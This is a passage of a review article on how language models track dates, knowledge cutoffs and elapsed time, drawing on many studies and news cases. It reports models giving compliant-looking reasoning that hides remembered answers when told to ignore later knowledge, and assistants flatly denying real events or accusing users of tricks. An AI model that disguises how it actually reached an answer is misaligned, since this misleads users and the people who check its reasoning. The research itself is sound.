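The year-shifted model scored 1.52, much worse than the 0.69 (log 2) it would have scored by giving each tense a probability of one half in every year. Little of this error can come from before 2050. The associative year is the *first* year in which the past tense is no longer the more probable one, so until then the model correctly favoured the past tense, and each of those years adds at most 0.69. The two results are consistent only if the model went back to favouring the past tense in many of the later years. Its "now" had therefore not moved to the 2050s, which the associative year alone does not show.

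Only one of the eight year-shifted models, the one aimed at 2029, matched its target exactly. The model aimed at 2041 changed tense at 2040, but it too scored worse than chance. The model aimed at 2223 changed tense at 2022, as though it had not been shifted.

Weight editing alters a small part of the network to change a particular association. To change the declarative year, the researchers edited one layer using sentences containing "The current year is". To change the associative year, they edited four layers using phrases like "In 2041 she", each paired with the tense that would be right if the target year were the present. For all eight target years they tried, the first edit moved the declarative year exactly to the target, and the second moved the associative year to within six years of it. Neither edit had much effect on the other year.

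The tense edit succeeded partly because its training phrases supplied most of the answers, covering 80 percent of the years between the old present and the new one. The edit also worked on wording it had not been trained on, but that doesn't show that it moved a single stored date. The paper doesn't report trying both edits in one model. Doing so might well correct both years, but the model's answer for the latest Olympic host would presumably still need a separate correction.

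### Larger models

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, and on OLMo2-7B. For seven of these ten models, the table shows how often each year matched the prompt exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
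| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Four of these models output any year given in the prompt, but the best of the four uses the right tense for only about half the targets. An assistant with this fault could date a letter 7 October 2026 and then write that something "will" happen in 2025.

The results do not all fit the paper's conclusion that the declarative year is shallow and easily shifted while the associative year is deeply ingrained. In Gemma 3 4B, the prompt shifted the tense more often than the stated year. The largest Gemma model did worse on both measures than the one less than half its size. The scoring also counts only exact matches, so a model whose tense always changed one year late would score zero, and the paper gives no average errors for these models.

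The researchers tested no frontier model. Given the rise from 1.1 to 53.3 percent between the two larger Qwen models, a much larger model might follow the prompt in both respects, but the results for Gemma are a reason not to count on it.

### Asking a model to forget

Past events are convenient for testing forecasting because their outcomes are already known, but those outcomes may also be in the model's training text. A common workaround is to tell the model to use only knowledge from before some earlier date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this simulated ignorance and compare it with true ignorance, in which the event happened after the model's training text ended.

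They used 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. By their account, 201 of the questions had been settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 came after the latest. They told every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups. The measure of failure is therefore

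gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions.

The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap that existed without it. It closed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder to suppress because the training text repeats them so often.

Next they asked the models to reason step by step before answering, and used GPT-4o to check the written reasoning for anything nobody could have known before 2023. It found none in 98.8 percent of the reasoning from the three models trained specifically to reason, and none in 98.2 percent from the other six. Yet the reasoning models had the larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067. Without the request for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.064, so writing out the reasoning didn't narrow the gap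 under the cutoff instruction.

Sometimes a model's reasoning openly includes later events. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 and listed the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications. More often, the reasoning shows no obvious sign of later knowledge. A Gemini model mentioned a historical rate of 10 to 20 percent, then gave a 4 percent chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It may have remembered that there was no ceasefire, but a well-informed person in January 2023 could have given the same estimate. One answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Li and colleagues rely on scores over many questions.

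They think reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, causes the larger gap in reasoning models. They suggest that it rewards both compliant-looking reasoning and correct answers, so the model learns to build an acceptable argument for an answer it remembers. They didn't test this. The gap may also arise because the three reasoning models remember more than the other six, some of which are much smaller.

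### Were the later questions harder?

The gap would mean little if the later questions were just harder. Li and colleagues checked this with forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. The human Brier scores were 0.232 for the earlier group and 0.243 for the later one, a difference of 0.011. For the models, the same table gives 0.11 and 0.24.

That difference of 0.13 probably comes from models without the cutoff instruction, although it is listed in the table as a result of simulated ignorance. I infer this because the instructed models' gaps were between 0.06 and 0.10, and 52 percent of 0.13 is about 0.07, which falls within that range. A gap of 0.07 is still about six times the human one.

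A second check compares two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a later cutoff, did better, with 0.136. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 versus 0.21), so it isn't the better forecaster in general. Each model's results also got worse abruptly at its own cutoff rather than at a common date, which is hard to explain by the difficulty of the questions.

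The details are less certain. The paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. If December is right, the model may have lacked information about some of these outcomes too. That should have made its score worse, so the discrepancy doesn't support the difficulty explanation. A bigger problem is that events from late 2024 belong to neither group under the paper's own rule for dividing the questions, and the main text doesn't explain how many such questions there were or where they came from. In one of the paper's examples of true ignorance, about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, the model's reasoning cites a news report of 25 November 2024. The model therefore had information about the situation and was clearly not limiting its reasoning to what was known in January 2023.

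The evidence that instructions leave some knowledge in use is good, because several different comparisons agree. The figure of 48 percent deserves less confidence.

### Remembering the economy

Economic statistics allow a sharper test, because a model that gives nearly exact growth figures quarter after quarter is unlikely to have forecast them. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked it for US GDP growth in each quarter up to 2023. The instruction's effect depended on where they put it.

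With the instruction only in the system prompt, GPT-4o answered for 50 of the 51 later quarters, with an average error of 0.05 percentage points. Its error was larger, 0.11 points, for the quarters it was allowed to know about. It was right 98 percent of the time about whether growth had exceeded 2.5 percent, compared with 40 percent for quarters after its real cutoff of October 2023.

When the instruction also appeared in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters, and its average error on the other 13 was 0.59 points. Putting the instruction only in the user's message had much the same effect. So whether a model seems to comply can depend on where the instruction appears, and a researcher who tried only one position could reach either conclusion.

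Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even the second result doesn't show the instruction working. Suppose a researcher wants the forecast that a model would have made at time *t*. The right model for the job has weights θ*ₜ*, trained only on what people knew at *t*. The researcher has a model with weights θ, trained on everything, and can add an instruction *P* to the question *Q*:

wanted: the best answer to *Q* under θ*ₜ*

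observed: the best answer to *Q* and *P* under θ.

Changing *P* does not change θ. If the answers get worse, the model may have stopped using information stored in θ, or it may be withholding it or imitating someone in 2010. All of these can produce the same output, so outputs alone may not show which one happened. An experiment on the model's activations might distinguish some of these cases, but none of the tests described here included one.

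Another of their tests concerned the S&P 500, the American share index. When GPT-4o was instructed to use no knowledge after 2015, its average error was 0.05 percent for days before that limit and 0.03 percent for days after it. A milder instruction let the model use knowledge up to the day before the one it was asked about. The average error was then 0.81 percent, but this proves little, because a model that remembered the previous day's close would be nearly right about the next. Its accuracy on the direction of the movement is better evidence, at 70 percent for days before its real cutoff and 42 percent for days after it.

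Hiding the date doesn't solve the problem either, because a text contains many other clues to when it was written. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' calls with investors, after replacing names, places, numbers and dates with placeholders. From one transcript, the model correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. For Apple, it named the right quarter and year 93 percent of the time.

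All this inflates forecasts more on some tasks than on others. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, estimated the effect by checking whether a model's forecasts were better for familiar texts. To measure familiarity, they took the 20 percent of tokens in a text to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averaged their log probabilities. If even these tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model was probably trained on the text or something close to it.

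One of their examples is a headline of 28 July 2020 about a government loan to Kodak. A model may well have also read the next day's report that the shares were up 318 percent. Across many such headlines, Llama-3.3's predictions of the next day's share price were clearly more informative when the text was familiar. When familiarity rose by one standard deviation, the link between prediction and return strengthened by more than a third. For news published after a model's release, which they tested with the older Llama 2, familiarity made no significant difference, as one would expect if Llama-3.3's advantage on familiar text came from memory.

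### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev of Russia's central bank devised a test that needs no answer key. A typical prompt bars the model from using knowledge from after 15 May 2002, sets today's date as 15 May 2005, and supplies current figures for interest rates, growth and inflation. The model has to forecast the interest rate a year later. A second prompt keeps the same figures and 2002 limit but changes today's date to one long after the model's release.

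If a model used only the figures and its knowledge up to 2002, the two sets of forecasts should look alike, because the figures are identical. If it draws on its memory of 2005 and 2006, the forecasts will differ, because only the first prompt will activate that memory. Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 this way, and the forecasts differed for all three.

One sample answer shows why reading the explanation isn't enough to tell whether a model used later information. The answer opens with a promise to use only information available up to May 2002, and nothing in it breaks that rule. It predicts an increase of about two percentage points, based on the interest rate rises of 1994 and 1999.

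A model can fail this test without having remembered the outcome. A person with no news since 2002 has missed three years if told it is 2005, and more than forty if told it is 2045. In the second case, they might reasonably trust old patterns less, even when given the same figures. A model might also handle a date in the distant future differently from any date it has read about. The test therefore shows reliably that the stated date matters, but less reliably why. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that passing it would not prove that nothing leaked.

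### Models that have read only old text

The surest way to keep a model from using later information is to train it only on text from before the chosen date. Gao and colleagues mention a 2025 project that did this, using only the data available at the end of each year. It produced ChronoBERT, with 149 million weights, and ChronoGPT, with 1.5 billion. Its developers used the models to recheck an earlier finding that language models can predict share returns from the news. They concluded that knowledge of the future had inflated the earlier results only modestly, so memory does not explain every good result on past data.

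Eliseev and Seleznev report that all the models of this kind they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models, and correspondingly worse. The size difference also complicates comparisons. If a small model trained only on text through 1999 forecasts the events of 2000 worse than a large modern one, the large model may have remembered the answers or may be better at forecasting. Separating these explanations would take a second small model of the same size, trained on later text as well.

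Alongside their labelled model, Dhingra and colleagues trained nine others, each with extra training on news from just one year between 2010 and 2018. On news from those years, the single-year models slightly outscored the labelled model, by 33.4 to 32.1. On news from 2019 and 2020, the model for 2018 scored 26.7 and the labelled model 29.5. Training on one year gave a closer fit to that year but worse performance on later ones. The nine models were also not truly confined to the past, since all of them started from a version of T5 that had already been trained on web pages from April 2019.

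For an assistant, the fine-tuning examples would have to be just as old, because they determine what year it says it is. The date of such a model is also fixed, so a historian who wanted answers from the perspective of 1913 and then of 1925 would need two models.

### A date that no training text has reached

Moving a model's "now" forwards is a different problem from moving it backwards, because a model can learn from text written in 1988 but has no training text from after its cutoff. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a language model as something like a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which people write text and developers collect and filter it. On this view, the model has to estimate the date of a passage from its words. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether such a model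 can generalise to future times, since all its data come from the past.

Suppose that a model's training text ends in December 2023, and a prompt begins like a newspaper report dated March 2040. Every passage in the training text with such a date was written before 2024, so it was a story, a forecast or a mistake. Write *F* for a passage of this kind and *G* for a genuine report from its stated date. By Bayes' theorem,

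P(*G* | dated 2040) / P(*F* | dated 2040) = [P(dated 2040 | *G*) / P(dated 2040 | *F*)] × [P(*G*) / P(*F*)].

The training text contains no genuine reports dated 2040, so the first factor on the right is zero. A model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in that text would treat a report with this date as fiction or speculation, and continue it as a novelist or futurist might.

But a model might learn something more general. Newspapers of 2021 follow those of 2020, and a reader could infer that there will be newspapers in 2040 and that the collection stopped before then. Both readings predict the existing training text equally well, so which one the model learns depends on how it generalises.

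The answer matters because Hubinger and colleagues would like to give a model an account of a researcher starting a project and have it predict a report of the outcome a year later. If the model took the later date as a sign of fiction, it would write a story about research, possibly a plausible one, instead of predicting the outcome.

The same reasoning applies to the date in a system prompt. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between giving a model a fact and giving it an *observation*, which here means words on a page. Even a document's web address is only an observation, and someone could have faked it. "The current date is 7 October 2026" might open a manual, a film script or a real conversation. Post-training can teach a model to rely on the date in a system prompt, and the jump from about 51 to 94.6 percent in van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment is a small example.

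Their results don't show that models read future dates as fiction, however. When the prompt set the year to 1988, OLMo2-1B still changed tense at 2022, just as it did with future dates. Plenty of genuine writing survives from 1988, so something other than a lack of future text must keep the change at 2022. A story set in 2058 would also normally describe the events of 2040 in the past tense, so a model that took the prompt as the start of a story should have changed tense at a later year.

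The labelled T5 model gives some evidence that a date can slightly improve a model's answers about the years just after its training text ends. On facts from 2019 and 2020, it scored 22.2, against 19.8 for the unlabelled model. Neither model could name the new holder of an office that had changed hands since 2018. The labelled model did better because it was more likely to keep the old answer when that answer was still correct.

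Dhingra and colleagues also looked at how its confidence changed for later years. They used statements such as "In 2022, the Space Needle will be in" and "In 2022, the NBA All-Star Game will be in", and limited the answers to a fixed list of cities or countries. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

which is zero if one answer has all the probability and highest if every answer is equally likely. As the year in the label advanced, the labelled model became more uncertain about things that change often, like the site of a yearly event. For things that change rarely or never, its uncertainty stayed mostly flat until 2022. After that it began to rise even for landmarks, which aren't going anywhere.

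The test used only 86 statements, which the researchers wrote themselves, and a model with fewer than a billion weights. But it suggests that a label's effect depends on how far its year is past the end of the training data. A label four years past the end of T5's training articles still had a sensible effect, and a typical assistant has to cover a gap of months or a year or two. However, T5 had seen a year in front of every passage in those articles, which is an advantage a typical assistant lacks.

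## Does a model know where its knowledge ends and how much time has passed?

Language models tend to name a date that is too early when asked for their knowledge cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked 35 models. Of the 23 whose developers had published a cutoff, six gave the developer's month and the other 17 gave an earlier date. The published dates are also only a rough guide, because a model's knowledge often thins out well before its training text ends.

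### Old pages in new crawls

Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly releases copies, or dumps, of a large part of the web. When models matched outdated versions of Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues blamed old pages in these dumps. To see how common such pages were, they searched the training data for copies of Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. They ignored copies that differed from every version by a fifth of their length or more. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023, even though the data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from that year.

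Developers try to remove duplicates before training, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of the Falcon models excluded wikipedia.org, but copies of its articles on other websites still got in. Successfully removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately includes its Wikipedia copy three times, which helps explain why models trained on it match March 2020 so sharply. Models trained on a version without the duplicates best matched an earlier date, because older copies from the web made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

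One model can have different effective cutoffs for different subjects. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model for tax advice and trusts its stated cutoff of 2023, although its version of the tax code is from 2022. Outsiders can trace such gaps to their cause only if the training data are public. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, one of the researchers says they also tested some closed models but couldn't verify those results.

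Recent events have another disadvantage, which is that people go on writing about an event for years. If *r*(*s*) is the rate at which people mention an event *s* months after it happens, then training text that ends at *c* contains about

*M*(*e*) = ∫₀^(*c* − *e*) *r*(*s*) d*s*

mentions of an event at time *e*, and this shrinks to zero as *e* approaches *c*. An election three years before the cutoff has court cases and histories behind it, while one in the last month has a few weeks of news. Cheng and colleagues did not measure this effect. But it would help explain why Anthropic's "reliable" date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is five months earlier than the end of its training data.

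### Testing models on the news

The perplexity method requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues used ordinary questions instead. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and selected by hand 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the news broke. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. They instructed each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 0 to 2 against the correct ones, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

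To find the cutoff, the researchers put the scores in order of date and ran a program that looks for sudden changes in the average. In its usual form, such a program divides the series so as to minimize

Σ (score − average of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks.

A new break is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 until November 2024, then its average fell in two steps about six weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that.

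Of the 35 models, 22 had more than one break. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may reflect separate stages of training, such as a first round on text up to early 2023 and a smaller update later. But the program fits flat segments, so it would also show a gradual decline in knowledge as one or more steps. Thirteen models from nine developers have a break in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine developers ended a training stage that month. The models may share a source of web text, or the questions may get harder from that point, which would hurt models with patchy knowledge most.

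Refusals also make the cutoff harder to measure, because "I don't know" scores zero whether or not the model could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of questions about events after its last break. Post-training might teach a model to decline questions about dates it knows something about, which would make the measured cutoff too early. Undeserved marks on questions from after the cutoff are a smaller problem. A Polish model built on one of Mistral's got full marks on 20 of 252 such questions, through lucky guesses or scoring mistakes, and the program still found its cutoff.

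### Where a model's stated cutoff comes from

The table compares three dates for seven of the models.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Last break in news scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | Oct 2023 | Oct 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Sep 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | Sep 2022 | Mar 2024 |
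| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Dec 2024 |

A model can't reliably learn its own cutoff from pre-training text, because most of that text predates any announcement about the model. If the developer doesn't supply the date in post-training or the system prompt, the model has to produce one from training text about language models in general, much of which concerns older models. When asked for its cutoff, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenChat 3.5 gave the same month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. The models seem to have copied the date from text by or about earlier assistants, although Pęzik and colleagues did not test that explanation. Copying would explain why the errors all put the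 cutoff too early, since a model can only copy from its predecessors.

A model could in principle estimate its cutoff from what it knows, much as van Adrichem and colleagues did from verb tense. But its estimate would again be too early, because its training data has little about the last few months before the cutoff. Even a correct answer is poor evidence of self-knowledge. All four Llama models gave their developer's official cutoff date, but the last break in each model's news scores came three to nine months earlier, so they had most likely learned that date.

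### Knowing the edge but not what lies inside it

A model might be wrong about the month of its cutoff and still recognize which facts it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one test, the model had to pick the right value from three or four options. In another, each value appeared twice, once with a statement that the model knew the answer and once with a statement that it was guessing.

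The researchers measured knowledge on 1,340 of the 2,226 facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would get about 27 percent of the 1,340 right. GPT-5 got 76 percent right but claimed to know only about 45 percent. The paper's other figures imply the 45 percent; the 38 percent it reports covers all 2,226 facts.

The next table splits the 1,340 facts at the point where each model's accuracy drops towards chance. "Denied" is the share of facts the model said it did not know, and "correct" is how often it still picked the right value for those facts.

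| Model | Before the drop: denied | Correct | After the drop: denied | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

GPT-5 does well on one part of the task. Its claims of knowledge stop in the third quarter of 2024, which is when its accuracy drops and also when its stated cutoff falls. But it denies knowing nearly half the earlier facts, and is right about three quarters of those. Suppose that it either remembers such a fact or guesses with the 33 percent accuracy it has after the drop. The share *k* that it remembers then satisfies

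0.75 = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.33,

so *k* is about 63 percent.

Some of these denials are reasonable. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct price, $55.51, from four options. A person who found one of the prices vaguely familiar might do the same. The gap between GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge is largest for share prices, where it was right 59 percent of the time and claimed knowledge 5 percent of the time. Still, the wording of the question affects the claims far more than it should. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume it was the month before the fact in question, its claims of knowledge fell from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 percent.

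Llama 3.3 has the opposite fault. Its accuracy on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know them until early 2023. On news questions, it had some knowledge until September 2023. The mid-2021 date depends on the accuracy threshold the researchers used to decide when knowledge ended. A somewhat looser threshold still left a gap of six or seven quarters between the end of the model's knowledge and the end of its claims, but even looser ones gave unstable dates.

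### Estimating today's date without a clock

Even a model that knew its exact cutoff would have to add the time elapsed since then to work out the current date. The undated thread *GPT-4o model says it's October 2023?* on OpenAI's user forum describes GPT-4o giving October 2023, its cutoff, as the current date. OpenAI released the model after that month, so this answer was wrong whenever a user asked.

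The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shows how far off this guess is. Pęzik and colleagues list its cutoff as 1 October 2023 and its release as 6 August 2024. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Suppose for simplicity that people used this version evenly between those two dates. Their conversations then took place between 10.2 and 28.4 months after the cutoff, and the average gap was

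(10.2 + 28.4) / 2 = 19.3 months.

This puts the best single guess for the date at 11 May 2025. The middle 80 percent of conversations fall between October 2024 and mid-December 2025. If the model has to name a year, it would be right 66 percent of the time with 2025, 27 percent with 2024, 8 percent with 2026, and never with 2023, the year of its cutoff.

People did not use the model evenly over time. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 and then brought it back for paying users, and by the end only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If use had declined in a straight line from release to nothing, the average gap would be about 16 months, making the average date of use early February 2025. But OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that programmers can still use the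 model through the API, and that use makes the average later. None of these corrections brings the answer close to October 2023.

Of course, a model can't look up its own retirement date. It would have to reason from earlier models. If *L* is the delay between cutoff and release and *U* is the time a model stays in use, even use gives an average gap of

*L* + *U* / 2.

In the dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected, *L* is about four months for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 months for gpt-oss-120b. If *U* is between one and two years, the average gap is between 10 and 25 months. A model that has no information about the current date could therefore sensibly guess that the date is a year or two after its cutoff, with a range from a few months to about three years.

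The two mistakes add up when a model gives too early a cutoff and then treats that date as the present. At release, Claude Sonnet 4 would have been 13 months behind and gpt-oss-120b nearly four years behind. If a model keeps relying on such a date, its answers may even contradict users who give the correct year.

Any dated clue in the conversation helps a model estimate the current date. If a user of GPT-4o mentions something that happened on 1 September 2025, the model can rule out every earlier date. Assuming its use is spread evenly over time, the best guess then moves to late November 2025.

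### Coming back to an old conversation

A date given at the start of a conversation will be wrong if the user returns weeks later. The conversation looks the same to the model after a minute or a month unless software adds the time to each message. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use such timestamps. In the test conversations, a model has already looked something up, and the user asks about it again after a short, medium or long gap. The model can reuse the old result or look it up again. A stock price needs to be checked again after a few minutes, but a published regulation usually does not.

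The Maryland group asked people which they would prefer, kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement, and scored 18 models by

½ × (share of wanted lookups made + share of unwanted lookups avoided).

Random choice would score 50 percent. Without timestamps, the best score was just above 55 percent, and with them, no model got above 65 percent. Most models responded to the timestamps mainly by looking things up more often, whether or not people wanted them to. They also looked things up more in longer conversations, as if the number of messages measured how much time had passed. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning less than 4 percent of the time.

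A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and extra training on some of the conversations greatly improved small open models. The information was therefore usable, but the models had not learned how to use it.

Newer models usually check the time when they have a clock tool. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which a user books an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, and returns 30 or 120 days after that date to ask how to plan the evening. Four models that show their reasoning checked a clock tool in 105 of 112 such conversations. The researchers also tried putting the date in the user's message or running the clock tool in advance. In 342 of 346 cases across all three set-ups, the models noted in their reasoning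 that the appointment had passed, but in 116 of those 342 they still told the user to prepare for it.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of those 116 answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none, so not all current models make this mistake. The test's design also makes the mistake somewhat more likely. The saved notes contain a plan to rest tonight and carry on tomorrow, and the user asks for advice based on what the model already knows, so a model that simply repeats the plan fails.

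When the researchers added a line stating that the appointment date had passed, the mistake fell from 73 of 123 matched cases to none. A separate test with explicit dates had shown that the models could do the calendar arithmetic without this line, but they often failed to adjust their advice to the result. A longer absence didn't reduce the mistake either. With the clock reading supplied in advance, the models treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days.

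### Judging how long something took

Models have learned a good deal about how time feels to people. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) wrote pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked people and language models which event felt longer. In one pair, a woman spends an evening doing chores in one story and watching a ceiling fan in the other. For this kind of pair, 70 percent of people's answers matched what psychology predicts, compared with an average of 84 percent for 14 models. Across five such illusions about duration, the models showed every effect that people did, usually more strongly. These tests measure knowledge of human experience, so a model could do well without being able to tell how long its own work takes.

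In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested models' sense of time by asking four of them to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The abstract reports estimates four to seven times too long, but this leaves out the two small open models, whose typical estimates were too short. The small models' estimates also had no significant correlation with the true durations, while GPT-5's had a moderate one (0.55).

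The difficulty is easy to see if we write the duration as

*T* = *n* / *r* + *w*,

where *n* is the number of tokens the model produces, *r* is its speed in tokens per second, and *w* is the time it waits for tools. A model might estimate *n* from the task, but *r* depends on the hardware and on how busy it is. Garikaparthi's example is a piece of code of 200 tokens, which might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. Nothing in the prompt reveals which machine the model is running on.

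Judging which of two tasks takes longer doesn't require knowing the speed at which they are done, as long as it is the same for both. But in 11 pairs where the task labelled as harder was the quicker one, GPT-5 correctly picked the longer task only twice. This suggests that it judges by apparent difficulty, although the sample is tiny and the times in some pairs differed by less than a second.

Having just done a task didn't help much in estimating how long it had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. On longer jobs, in which it wrote and ran programs over many steps, it underestimated, giving 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

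## What does a model do with news from after its cutoff?

An assistant without a search tool cannot check claims about events after its training cutoff, so it has to judge them by what it already knows. Some assistants have dismissed real events as false or fictional, and one refused to accept what year it was. Such denials follow from ordinary reasoning about evidence if the model assumes that no time has passed since its cutoff.

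### Three public failures

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access a day early and told the model that it was 2025, but it did not accept this, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy tried to prove the date, the model replied that he was tricking it. It accepted the date after a single Google search, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It then apologised and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

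Karpathy's claim should have been easy to accept, since people often use a model a year or more after its cutoff. Gemini kept giving the year as 2024, which implied that someone was using it almost as soon as its training text ended.

The second case concerned an event only hours old. Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro (Fortune, 2026). Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, WIRED asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the search service Perplexity, about the invasion. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

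In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's system did not. ChatGPT even listed possible reasons for the user's supposed confusion: sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or a mix-up with sanctions and criminal charges. A reader who had heard only part of the news might well have found this convincing.

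The third case involved simple arithmetic. In January 2026, a user asked Google whether 2027 was next year. According to Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026), AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results, answered that next year was 2026. Firstpost found that it gave the current year as 2025, which was consistent with that answer. Briefly's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* describes another answer, in which AI Overview correctly gave the current year as 2026 but said that next year would be 2028.

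ChatGPT 5.2 also began by denying that 2027 was next year, then wrote that the current year was 2026 and corrected itself. Claude made a similar correction partway through an answer to Futurism, while Gemini 3 answered correctly. These corrections suggest that a model may start with "no" because that was the right answer in nearly all the text it trained on. It writes one token at a time, so once it has written "the current year is 2026", the rest of the answer can build on those words. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in a small model, which repeated the year in its prompt but hardly changed its verb tenses.

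These are single cases, too few to establish how often assistants fail. WIRED tested a handful of products on one morning, and an assistant can answer the same question differently a minute later.

### How a denial follows from the wrong date

Suppose that a user mentions a surprising event. Write *E* for the event having happened between the model's cutoff and the conversation, and *R* for the user's report. By Bayes' theorem,

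P(*E* | *R*) / P(not *E* | *R*) = [P(*R* | *E*) / P(*R* | not *E*)] × [P(*E*) / P(not *E*)].

The first factor on the right is how much more likely users are to make such a report if the event happened than if it did not. The second is the odds of the event before anyone mentioned it, which depend on how much time has passed.

Suppose a well-informed person at the cutoff would have given the event a 3 percent chance of happening in any one year. The probability that it happens within *t* years is then 1 − 0.97^*t*. Suppose also that a report of the event is 100 times as likely when the event has happened as when it hasn't.

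| Assumed time since the cutoff | Probability before the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
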